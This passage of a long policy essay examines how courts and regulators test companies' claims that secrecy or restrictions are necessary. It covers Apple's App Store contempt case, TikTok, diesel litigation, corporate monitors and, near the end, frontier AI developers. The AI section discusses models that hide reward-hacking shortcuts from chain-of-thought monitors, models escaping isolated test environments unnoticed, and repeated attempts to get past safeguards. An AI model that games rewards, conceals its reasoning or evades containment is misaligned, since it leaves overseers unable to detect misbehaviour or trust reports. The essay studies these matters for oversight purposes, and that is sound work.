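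Apple told the court it had complied. It said its restrictions on links protected users' privacy and security, and it based the commission on a study by the consulting firm Analysis Group. Epic disputed this in March 2024, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard seven witnesses over six days that May. She began to suspect that Apple was withholding information and had made up its justification for use in the litigation. She ordered Apple to produce all its documents about how it had chosen the commission and the rules for links. Epic had not asked for such documents before the hearing, so without the order she would have had to rely largely on Apple's witnesses.

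The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit described the documents in a December 2025 opinion, reprinted in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026). In May 2023 Apple compared two proposals. One had no commission but restricted the wording, appearance and placement of links. The other had a 27% commission but few restrictions. Apple estimated how much revenue each would cost it, then adopted both the commission and the restrictions.

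Apple's staff had also studied "breakage", the share of customers who give up when a link takes them to a website. A developer that sells through Apple's own payment system keeps 70% of the price. Let c be the commission on linked purchases, p the cost of processing the payment and b the breakage. At the same price, a link earns the developer more only if:

(1 − b) × (1 − c − p) > 0.70.

Apple believed that payment processing would cost developers more than 3%. If it costs 5% (a hypothetical figure), a developer who pays the 27% commission on link purchases keeps 68% of the price, which is less than the developer would keep from an in-app purchase, even if every customer who follows the link completes the purchase. Without the commission, the developer earns more from the link unless more than about 26% of customers give up. Apple had calculated a similar tipping point itself. The judge found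 no evidence that any developer had chosen to use links and pay the commission.

Apple had picked the commission rate in July 2023, but the Analysis Group study it relied on was dated January 2024. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called Apple's reliance on the study "a sham". Alex Roman, Apple's vice-president of finance, had testified that the company decided on the commission on 16 January 2024, the day it introduced the new rules. The judge found that he had lied under oath. In her contempt ruling of 30 April 2025, she referred Apple and Roman to federal prosecutors for possible criminal contempt proceedings.

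The most quoted documents show Apple's staff discussing how to make the warning screen "scarier" and choosing the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary". These remarks are ambiguous on their own, since the designer of an honest warning about fraud might also want it to alarm people. Apple's behaviour elsewhere is better evidence. It required no warning when customers paid another company for physical goods. It also said that links which log customers in automatically could leak private information, yet it let developers use them for purposes other than outside purchases.

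### Documents that lawyers had seen

Apple tried to withhold many of the documents under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers made to get or give legal advice. It later withdrew or lost most of these claims.

Many business documents also contain some legal advice, and judges in the Ninth Circuit ask what the primary purpose of such a document was. Apple's appeal focused on two presentations about how to respond to the injunction. Each opened with a slide about what the injunction required, but the remaining slides were mostly about revenue, and the court had already let Apple redact the legal advice. Apple argued that the presentations existed only because of a court order, but the appeals court held that this did not make them legal advice.

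The ruling makes it harder for a company to hide a business decision by involving its lawyers. It may also lead staff to put less in writing, and judges would then learn less from the records they order companies to produce.

### The appeals

The Ninth Circuit upheld the findings of contempt and bad faith. It considered Apple's privacy and security reasons irrelevant because the injunction prohibited the conduct whatever the reason. It also saw no clear error in the trial judge's view that those reasons were a pretext. The court therefore did not have to decide whether customers need a warning before they pay on a website, and Apple may still show them a neutral message.

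Apple's bad faith did not settle what it may charge, either. Gonzalez Rogers had banned all commissions on purchases outside apps. The appeals court agreed that Apple's 27% commission was prohibitive but did not rule that every commission would be, and it sent the ban back to her to reconsider. The court also allowed Apple to stop developers from displaying their own payment options more prominently than Apple's.

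In June 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to review the contempt finding against Apple (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). iClarified's *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026) reports that the review is limited to one legal question. In its brief that month, Apple (2026) relied on cases in which courts punished a company only for what an order clearly prohibits within its "four corners". Apple has since argued that it should not be punished for violating an injunction's "spirit", according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. By late November, 32 states, the District of Columbia and companies including Spotify and Microsoft had urged the justices to uphold the ruling (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

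If Apple wins, it may escape some or all of the contempt finding. It could still lose on two of the link restrictions, which the Ninth Circuit held violated the injunction's express terms. A win would not change the evidence that Apple chose its commission six months before the study that was supposed to justify it.

### TikTok's assurance about servers in China

Apple's documents contradicted its testimony because people inside the company knew when and why it had set the commission. Searching a company's emails is less useful if the company itself believes a mistaken claim.

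Ireland's data protection authority spent several years investigating how TikTok gave engineers in China access to European users' data. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok denied storing that data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the authority that some of the data had been stored there, which it had discovered in February, according to Kildare Nationalist's *TikTok fined €530 million by Ireland's watchdog* (2025).

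On 2 May the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) announced a €530 million fine against TikTok and gave the company six months to comply with the GDPR or suspend the transfers. TikTok said it would appeal (The Irish Times, *TikTok fined 530m by Irish data protection watchdog*, 2025).

The case against TikTok depended on whether the company could show that the data was properly protected when staff in China opened it remotely, not on the servers. TikTok had itself identified Chinese counter-espionage and anti-terrorism laws that differ from EU standards, but had not properly assessed the risk that the Chinese authorities would use them to get the data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China*. Duball's *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban* noted that the authority was considering what to do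 about the incorrect assurance. The authority opened a second inquiry in July 2025.

TikTok may have believed its own assurance until February 2025. If so, its earlier emails would have contained the same error, and the authority's power to demand documents would not have helped. Someone had to check the servers or the records of where data went to find the error. An authority that relies on such a statement should ask how the company knows it is true and when anyone last checked.

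### Secrecy as a necessity claim

Companies that hand over internal records often insist on keeping them from rivals and the public. This is also a necessity claim, because they say they need secrecy to protect their business. A court can ask whether publication would harm the business and whether a narrower restriction would prevent that harm. AI developers make similar claims when they redact their risk reports.

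In the English diesel litigation, the manufacturers redacted the technical settings at the centre of the case, such as the values at which software adjusted the emission controls. They removed these even from the pleadings, in which each side sets out its case. The claimants and three campaign groups asked the High Court for complete versions.

In England anyone can normally obtain the pleadings in a case, so the manufacturers had to justify an exception. For most other documents in the court's files, someone outside the case needs permission and has to explain how access would advance open justice.

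In July 2025 Mr Justice Constable ordered the immediate release of the unredacted pleadings. According to Duane Morris' *English Court Gives Green Light For Public To Access Unredacted Pleadings* (2025), he found no evidence that the settings mattered to newer cars, which must meet stricter standards. The software of many of the cars was already online. Extracting the settings takes skill, so publication may have saved rivals some work, but it revealed nothing they could not have found themselves.

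Constable added that the public interest would have outweighed even a serious commercial risk, because the allegations were grave and credible. On this reasoning, a company may have to publish even if it proves that it needs secrecy to protect its business.

Most of the manufacturers had weakened their position during the hearing by accepting that people could hear the figures at the trial and report them. A competitor could then have sent someone to take notes, so redacting the same figures from the pleadings would mainly have inconvenienced people who could not attend.

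Constable had no doubt that the manufacturers had been "over-zealous" in redacting documents and marking them confidential. He also recognised that they had been working to a tight timetable and had marked many documents as a precaution. Mercedes had lost a similar dispute in early 2024, when Cockerill lifted confidentiality from almost all the disputed documents. But later that year Mercedes persuaded Constable to protect some technical details from an earlier hearing, mainly because the public could understand what the hearing was about without them.

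### Between secrecy and publication

The usual compromise in English courts is a confidentiality ring, a court order that lets only a restricted group of people see certain documents and limits what they may do with them. The diesel case had a ring for each group of claimants and the manufacturer they were suing, and another covering the claimants and all the lead manufacturers. A claimant who thought a document did not belong in the ring could ask for its release, but had to explain why release was reasonable and necessary.

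For the trial, the manufacturers proposed sorting the documents into three colours:

| Colour | Who could hear the contents in court | What people could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Anyone | Report them |
| Amber | Anyone | At first, not report them until the court had decided; in the revised proposal, report whatever was read out |
| Red | Only the lead parties' lawyers and expert witnesses | Use them only for the case, unless the court later relaxed the restriction |

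The original amber rule was impractical. A journalist who heard a figure in open court might have committed contempt by printing it, and would have needed constant warnings about which figures were secret. Mercedes wanted the settings classified as red, which would have meant clearing the courtroom whenever anyone discussed them.

Limiting access to lawyers and named experts protects a company by keeping its competitors' engineers out, and still gives the other side someone who can test the technical claims. Edward Felten, for example, received parts of the Windows source code under a court order when he worked for the US government against Microsoft. But the experts cannot discuss what they find with other specialists who might notice an error, and the public has to trust the experts.

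A company can give everyone a summary that removes the sensitive details but describes what they show, often by replacing an exact figure with a range. Whether this is enough depends on the range. If the payment service has to stop at least 95 in 100 attacks, a summary stating that hardware keys stop "between 90 and 100" doesn't show whether they meet that requirement. A range of 95 to 100 would show that they do without revealing the exact figure. Someone who has seen the original therefore needs to check the summary, and a member of a confidentiality ring or a named expert can do this.

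These methods also suit secrets that would be dangerous to publish, such as an unrepaired security flaw. The harm from such a flaw depends on how many people know about it, so showing it to five experts is much safer than putting it online, and it may be enough for a regulator.

### What a regulator misses without the power to demand records

A regulator that cannot compel a company to produce documents sees only what the company volunteers. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a necessity claim is sound, and the company shows it a favourable memo. Large companies write many memos, so perhaps 90% of companies with a sound claim could find one, but so could 70% of those with an unsound claim. The chance that the claim is sound rises only to

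0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

A full search would be more informative. If it turns up a favourable memo and nothing to contradict it for 80% of sound claims but only 10% of unsound ones, the chance rises to about 89%. (All these percentages are invented.)

A company may have no records to hand over, even when a regulator has the power to demand them. The French competition authority asked Apple for internal documents explaining the layout of its privacy settings and received none. But a regulator with that power can reasonably draw a conclusion from receiving nothing. If the company was free to refuse the request, the regulator cannot tell whether the company has nothing to show, has something to hide or simply wants privacy.

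Without Apple's records, outsiders could see the 27% commission, the rules for links and the warning screen, and a developer who knew its own payment costs could calculate that links would lose money. But they could not have known that Apple had made the same calculation, that it had considered a version with no commission, or that it had chosen the rate before it had the study.

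## Independent monitors and auditors

Internal records show only what a company did before it handed them over, and the company can change the practice afterward. A practice can also stop being necessary, as Comcast's second congestion system eventually did. Authorities therefore sometimes appoint an outsider, or make the company hire one, to keep checking for months or years.

A court can only decide whether a practice is necessary at the time of its ruling. If t is the date, the claim becomes:

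s(d, t) < L for every acceptable alternative d that exists at t.

Suppose the payment service that bans altered phones needs to stop 95 attacks in 100, and hardware keys stop 93 this year but 97 next year. A judge would be right to uphold the ban this year, but the ruling would be out of date next year, when hardware keys would be enough. A monitor could notice the change if told to look for it, but most monitors only check whether the company keeps its promises.

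### Who appoints, who pays and who reads the report

The company normally pays for the monitor, because otherwise taxpayers would. This can weaken the monitor's independence, since a monitor that hopes to be hired again has a reason not to upset the company. An authority can reduce the problem by approving the appointment, limiting how many years the monitor may serve, or forbidding it to sell the company other services. But even an independent monitor will find little if the company chooses which documents to show or writes its own standard.

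A company will show more to a monitor who reports only to the regulator, but then outsiders cannot spot the monitor's mistakes.

Four systems have handled these choices differently. In Britain, a trustee monitored Google's plans for its Chrome browser. In the United States, a committee oversees the remedies in an antitrust case about Google's search engine, and an accounting firm assessed Facebook's privacy programme. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to have a yearly audit.

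| | Chrome trustee | Search committee | Facebook assessor, 2012 order | DSA auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Google, with the regulator's approval | The Justice Department, the states and Google nominate one member each; those three select two more; the court appoints all five | Facebook, with the regulator's approval | The platform |
| What the monitor may inspect | Data flows and access controls inside Google | Documents, source code and algorithms | The privacy programme | Relevant data and premises; staff must answer questions |
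| Standard | Google's promises on data use and fair treatment of rivals | The court's judgment | Controls that Facebook's management had described | The obligations in the DSA |
| Who sees the result | The regulator, which published summaries | The authorities and the court; Google sees recommendations and the basis for them | The regulator; the public got redacted versions | Regulators, then the public, with confidential parts removed |

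### Google's plan to remove third-party cookies

In January 2020 Google said it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years to protect users' privacy. These cookies come from companies other than the one whose website a person is visiting, and advertisers use them to recognise the same person on many sites. Google planned to replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools inside the browser for choosing ads and measuring their results.

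Rival advertising companies depended on the cookies, while Google could still learn about people from its own services. The CMA, the British authority that also investigated Apple's browser rule, opened a case in January 2021. The CMA (2025) later explained that rivals had little confidence in Google's stated intentions, partly because Google had a commercial interest in the outcome and nobody independent was checking its plans. Rivals also knew less than Google about how it would choose between possible designs. In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google and closed the investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law. Google promised to consult the industry, to involve the CMA and the ICO in the design, and not to favour its own advertising business.

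Google appointed ING Bank as monitoring trustee. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, ING checked whether Google kept its promises about data use and discrimination, and whether it tried to get around them. Because a bank may lack the expertise to judge browser software, ING appointed S-RM, a consulting firm, as its technical expert in September 2022. The CMA said S-RM's main task was to analyse who had access to data inside Google and where the data went. The CMA also reported that Google marked advertisers' data for extra protection and set rules for contact between its Chrome and advertising staff.

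ING raised no concerns in its first report, and it had not told the CMA of any breach by the time the CMA (2024) reviewed April to September 2024. These results deserve some weight because a technical expert was examining the systems. However, Google's promise to limit its use of data for advertising was to take effect when it removed the cookies, which it never did. A clean report on that promise could therefore show only that the preparations were in order.

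The trustee did not have to decide whether privacy required Google to remove the cookies at all.

### What the market tests measured

The CMA also wanted to know how well the new tools worked. It designed a set of tests with Google, which advertising companies and publishers could run in their own businesses. The CMA's *Testing of Google’s Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) describes four groups of randomly chosen browsers, together about 10% of Chrome traffic:

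| Group | Share of traffic | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 1% | Used | Testers did not use them to choose ads |
| Label only | 7.5% | Available, but testers were meant to ignore them | Used |
| Cookies blocked | 0.75% | Blocked | Used |
| Both blocked | 0.25% | Blocked | Blocked |

Testing ran through the first half of 2024. Publishers earned about 30% less for each ad shown without cookies, even with Google's tools. There was some evidence that Google's own sites would lose less than its business of placing ads on other sites, although YouTube's losses were similar to those of independent advertising companies.

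The label-only group probably made the tools look worse than they were. A tester that ignored the cookies might bid for ad space against companies that still used them, and lose auctions it could have won if nobody had cookies. Google solved this in the smaller groups by blocking the cookies for everyone, but some testers could not get enough data from so little traffic. The CMA also expected results to improve as more companies adopted the tools and Google developed them further, so 30% may be too high a forecast.

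Because many companies ran their own tests, Google would have found it hard to slant the results. The results are good evidence of what the change would have cost publishers. But nobody measured how much privacy users gained, so the tests could not show whether a design that cost publishers less would have protected users as well.

### Why the CMA released Google

In July 2024 Google dropped the plan to remove the cookies and proposed to ask users whether to keep them. In April 2025 it dropped that proposal too. The CMA then proposed to end the commitments, and all fifteen respondents to its consultation objected. Several warned that Google could change its mind, since its announcement did not rule this out.

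The CMA answered that its concerns had depended on a plan that no longer existed. It relied on Google's announcement and a written answer that Google had "no plans to make any material changes" to the cookie settings. It also noted that it can fine companies for giving it false information. It released Google on 17 October 2025, the same day Google announced it was retiring several of the tools.

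The objectors had a point, because a company that truthfully has no plans in April can still make some in May. But the CMA can open a new case if that happens, and monitoring a change that nobody intends to make burdens everyone involved.

Google's retreat also bears on its original claim, since the company evidently did not consider removing the cookies indispensable. The retreat is weaker evidence about what privacy requires, because Google may have kept the cookies to avoid losing revenue or having further trouble with regulators.

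### A committee to judge Google's privacy objections

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. His final judgment, which took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years, requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google's lawyers had repeatedly warned that sharing data could harm users' privacy (Michigan Public, 2025). Searches can reveal an illness or a debt, and can sometimes identify a person even without a name attached.

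The judgment leaves the Justice Department and the states to decide which privacy and security safeguards Google must apply before it shares users' data, so Mehta did not have to either accept or dismiss this objection. The department and the states must consult a technical committee of five experts on the decision. Google then has six months to put the safeguards in place, according to the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The committee also audits the companies that receive the data and recommends security standards for them.

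Google (2025) had objected that a similar proposal gave its opponents "unilateral" control over the safeguards. Judge Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) gave Google a broad right to object in court, though he was "wary of being called in as a referee" on small details.

The privacy safeguards will largely determine how useful the data is. One method is to share only searches that many people have made. In Europe, where the Digital Markets Act also requires Google to share search data, Google left out searches made by fewer than about 30 signed-in users. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, complained that this removed about 99% of distinct searches. Rare searches carry the most privacy risk, but they are also the ones on which a small search engine has the least data of its own. A committee with access to Google's data can test where to set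 the threshold, which a judge could hardly do from two opposing expert reports.

Mehta did not want to rely on audits alone to catch a competitor that misuses the data. "Audits are conducted in hindsight, not with foresight," he wrote. An accurate report about a leak does little for users whose search histories have already leaked, so he also required each competitor to qualify again every year.

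### Setting up the committee

Committee members must not have worked recently for Google or its rivals, according to PYMNTS. The rule can exclude only recent ties, because many people who understand large search systems learned about them at a few companies. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* notes that the chair, Tammy Savage, used to work for Microsoft, and Gerry Campbell for AOL. Google's nominee is John Abowd, a Cornell economist who previously led work at the US Census Bureau on protecting personal data in published statistics.

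Google pays for the committee. PYMNTS reported that the Justice Department and the states wanted full-time members paid like senior Silicon Valley executives, but that Google disagreed about the workload and pay.

Another dispute was about what Google may see. Competitors have to give the committee confidential information, including their business plans. For most recommendations, Google wanted its lawyers to receive everything from third parties that the committee had considered. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), Mehta limited this to the information the committee relied on for the important parts of a recommendation, because he feared that rivals would otherwise hold back. Google can ask for more, but it may struggle to identify a document the committee wrongly ignored if it does not know the document exists.

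The first three members were appointed in January 2026, but negotiating their contracts took until 30 March. On 2 April the authorities passed on the committee's request to interview a Google employee about security standards. By 4 May Google had not named one, according to the Justice Department. Mehta approved the last two members that month and refused to suspend the remedies during the appeal. The Justice Department and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's staff and limits on their later employment.

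The authorities had expected competitors to start receiving data in late autumn 2026 at the earliest. In October Google told the court that measures the authorities had proposed went beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides also asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). So far the committee's record shows more about how long it takes to set up a monitor than about how well a monitor can judge a privacy objection.

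Even full compliance with the remedies may not achieve what the court wanted. Google could deliver every file on time, with all the required safeguards, and the data might still be of little use to a rival. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) argues that both compliance with the remedies and their effectiveness need monitoring.

### The assessors who approved Facebook's controls

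In 2012, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about their privacy. The settlement required it to run a comprehensive privacy programme for 20 years and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) for the assessments.

In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about as many as 87 million people. Only about 270,000 had installed his app, and most of the others were their friends. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, when *The Guardian* reported it. PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated "with sufficient effectiveness" between February 2015 and February 2017.

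PwC examined Facebook management's assertion that the privacy programme met the terms of the settlement, using criteria that management had also set. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray criticised such assessments for relying heavily on what companies say about themselves. PwC could confirm that Facebook had a rule against selling users' data and that developers had to accept it. But the FTC later alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access to data, and enforced its rules inconsistently.

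Much of Kogan's data collection was allowed by Facebook's own settings at the time, and he broke the rules by passing the data on, which happened outside Facebook's systems. To find this kind of misuse, an assessor would have had to contact developers and ask what they had done with the data. Suppose that 1% of developers misuse data and that a check always reveals it. The chance of finding at least one case among n randomly chosen developers is:

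1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Checking 100 developers gives a 63% chance, and checking 300 gives 95%. The chances would be lower in practice because some developers would lie. But an assessor who only reads Facebook's policy has no chance, however carefully the policy is written.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter FTC order. Assessors must now gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook must not mislead them, and the FTC can remove them. They also report every quarter to a privacy committee of the company's board.

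In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. This suggests that the stricter rules made the assessments more thorough, although the FTC was seeking further restrictions at the time and had reason to emphasise the worst findings. Meta (formerly Facebook) called the FTC's move a political stunt.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

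The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. Fees cannot depend on the result. The company still chooses the auditor, and large accounting firms did many of the first audits.

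Most of the first reports appeared in late 2024. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion could be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so many platforms got a negative opinion even though the auditors found that they met most of their obligations. The overall opinion is a poor guide to how serious the failures were, because a late transparency report counts the same as a failure to deal with a risk to children.

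An auditor may also decline to reach a conclusion but must explain why. Auditors did this repeatedly, especially for obligations that the European Commission was already investigating at the same company. They did not all divide the law into the same number of items, so a percentage for the whole round would mean little. An accounting firm may understandably not want to reach a conclusion before the Commission does, but declining to do so left some of the most disputed practices without an audit opinion.

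Many of the obligations are also vague. For example, a platform must respond to complaints in a "timely" manner and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it creates. EU rules require the company to give auditors the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. If an auditor adopts them, the company has in effect set its own standard. The auditor can then reliably confirm that the platform answers complaints within its own ten-day limit without checking whether it could answer them in two.

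### What a monitor can establish about a necessity claim

Audits are most useful for establishing whether a practice exists as the company describes it. An auditor with access to the systems can trace where data goes and check again after the next software update. The EU's platform auditors and the trustee's technical expert were well placed to do this. PwC's work on Facebook shows that an audit is of little use if the auditor mainly checks the company's description against the company's own statements.

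It is harder to audit whether the practice serves its stated purpose, because auditors have to measure results. The British tests of Google's tools did this, and they took months of work by Google, a regulator and many other companies.

Monitors seldom learn whether an alternative would work as well as the company's practice, because they are rarely required to find out. The search committee is an exception, since it must help choose safeguards that protect users and still leave competitors with useful data. An authority could give other monitors a similar task by setting in advance the level an alternative must reach and asking them each year whether any available alternative now reaches it. Proposals for auditing AI developers could include the same instruction. Monitors would then need engineers and a budget for experiments, as well as the right to inspect the company's files.

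## What frontier AI developers say safety requires and what the law lets officials check

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, often say that safety requires them to restrict who can use a model, hide part of its output or black out passages in a risk report. They also describe limits they have set for themselves, such as testing dangerous models only on isolated computers. Outsiders usually have little evidence about these self-reported safety constraints except what the developer chooses to publish.

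### Three kinds of constraint

| What the developer says | Example | What a reviewer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requires us to withhold or restrict this | Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations | Whether a milder restriction would prevent enough harm |
| We cannot do more without losing something essential | A developer will not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its cheating | Whether the extra step causes the loss, and whether another version of it would not |
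| We have imposed this limit and it holds | OpenAI said it tested experimental models under strict control | Whether the limit exists and whether anything has got past it |

When a developer says it must withhold something or cannot do more, it is claiming necessity, so a reviewer has to compare its design with the alternatives. OpenAI made the same kind of claim, about performance rather than safety, when it said it could not train leading models without copyrighted works. Whether a limit holds, by contrast, is a question of fact, and a reviewer does not need to design a better testing environment to find out whether a model escaped from the existing one.

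The facts can still be hard to get, because a developer may not notice when a model escapes. A single known escape would disprove the claim that no model can get out, but the absence of recorded escapes is weak evidence for that claim if the developer was likely to miss one. As a hypothetical example, suppose that models escape five times and the developer has an independent 30% chance of noticing each escape. There is about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that it notices none of them and reports in good faith that its isolation works.

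### Why OpenAI hid its models' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call this text a chain of thought and can search it for signs that the model is cheating or planning something harmful. OpenAI decided not to show users the raw text when it released o1, its first model of this type, in September 2024.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. It hoped to monitor the reasoning and did not want users to see an "unaligned" chain of thought directly. It also said it had weighed user experience and competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on its reasoning text.

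These reasons need separate tests. OpenAI's staff can monitor the reasoning even if users see it too, so monitoring does not directly require secrecy. But there is an indirect argument for secrecy. If millions of customers could read the raw text, some would complain about rude or alarming passages, and OpenAI might be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which would then be a worse guide to what the model was doing. A less restrictive alternative would be to show the text, promise not to train on it, and have an auditor check the promise.

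If the raw text is long and confusing, OpenAI could put it behind a button. If it sometimes contains dangerous instructions, a filter could remove them, though somebody would have to measure how many it missed.

Hiding the text clearly helps prevent copying, because rivals cannot train on text they cannot see. But preventing copying is a commercial reason, and European competition law does not accept a dominant company's own commercial interests as an objective justification. A developer could argue that copying is also a safety risk, because a rival would copy the abilities and leave out the safeguards. The developer would then have to show how much hiding the text slows the rival down.

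By mid-2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all showing users summaries of their models' reasoning. A summary is less restrictive than showing nothing, but users cannot tell what it leaves out. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, published in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, argues that the choice of what to show also determines whether outside auditors can interpret a model after its release, so it is not simply a technical choice.

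Other products weaken the claim that reasoning has to stay hidden. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed users the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later, before switching to summaries. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models that anyone can download and run, and whose full reasoning is visible. It advised developers to filter that reasoning before showing it to users. OpenAI evidently did not think that every model's reasoning must be secret, but gpt-oss was less capable than its best models, so OpenAI had less to lose if a rival copied it.

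### Why developers avoid training on the reasoning

A developer can choose whether to train on a model's reasoning regardless of whether it publishes that reasoning. The evidence for not training on the reasoning is much better than the evidence for hiding it.

In March 2025 OpenAI reported that its reasoning models often stated their intentions in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second language model could read this text and flag misbehaviour. It also reported that strong supervision of the reasoning itself could teach models to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) added that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs, so a developer that makes the reasoning unreliable loses a useful safeguard.

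The danger is clearest when developers penalize a model for shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. If the penalty also covers the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

In a hypothetical example, a model takes 40 shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. After such training, it takes 35 and mentions five. Anyone who read only the reasoning would think the model had become much more honest, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 10 to 30.

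To measure the effect, a developer could train several copies of the same model with the penalty and several without it, then count shortcuts by what the models did, not what they wrote. Even a clear result would apply only to the penalty tested. OpenAI warned about strong supervision, which leaves open whether a mild penalty would do as much damage. A developer could also penalise the shortcut itself whenever it finds one by other means. To show that it cannot do more about cheating, the developer would have to test these options too.

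A developer that has decided not to train on reasoning could still do so by mistake, for example if a penalty covers more text than its engineers intended. Until someone examined the training run, its managers could give false assurances in good faith, as TikTok may have done about its servers in China.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company then considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share a base model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards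 in areas such as cybersecurity.

Anthropic kept this arrangement in later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are again the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

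The April claim was that no available safeguard reached the required level, or in the notation used earlier:

s(d, April) < L for every safeguard d.

By June, Anthropic had safeguards it considered good enough. Its engineers may have improved them, its managers may have accepted a lower L, or the April judgement may have been too cautious. Outsiders cannot tell from the release dates which explanation is correct. They could tell from the company's test results for April and June, provided that the company had written down L before it ran the tests.

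Fable and Mythos also offer an unusually clean comparison. Apple could argue that a Mac and an iPhone face different threats, but these two products have the same model inside, so if testers give both the same tasks, any large difference in the results should come from the safeguards. The following figures are invented:

| Version | Attack tasks completed, per 100 | Legitimate security tasks completed, per 100 |
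|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 80 | 90 |
| Fable | 4 | 60 |
| Fable with a narrower filter | 8 | 84 |

On these figures, Fable's safeguards stop 95% of the attacks that Mythos can carry out, but they also stop a third of the legitimate work. The safeguards are therefore useful, but whether they need to be so broad depends on how many successful attacks the public can tolerate. Only Fable meets a limit of five per 100 tasks, while the narrower filter would meet a limit of ten and allow 24 more legitimate tasks in every 100. Anthropic could probably build a version with the narrower filter more easily than Edward Felten could remove a browser from Windows, but an outsider would need Anthropic's help.

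The testers would have to let attackers try repeatedly. A safeguard that fails on 2% of attempts looks strong in a single test, but someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

Records of actual use would be much harder to interpret than these tests. If few people misuse Mythos, that may be because Anthropic approved its users, so a low rate would not show that the public version needs no safeguards. A test of the two models also cannot show whether Anthropic has to restrict Mythos to approved organisations. The alternatives include identity checks and closer monitoring for a larger group of customers, which Anthropic could test by widening access in stages and counting attempts at misuse.

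### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to letting officials run such tests themselves. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can ask a developer for technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code.

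After an evaluation, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to provide information or access.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail for companies that sign it. Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks. Before a release, they also report why they consider the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Stating such conditions would be useful for any necessity claim that may go out of date. After the release, signatories are supposed to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly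 safe to one already assessed. Outsiders would need both to test the claims about hidden reasoning and restricted release, and companies can give evaluators this access without publishing either.

### California and New York

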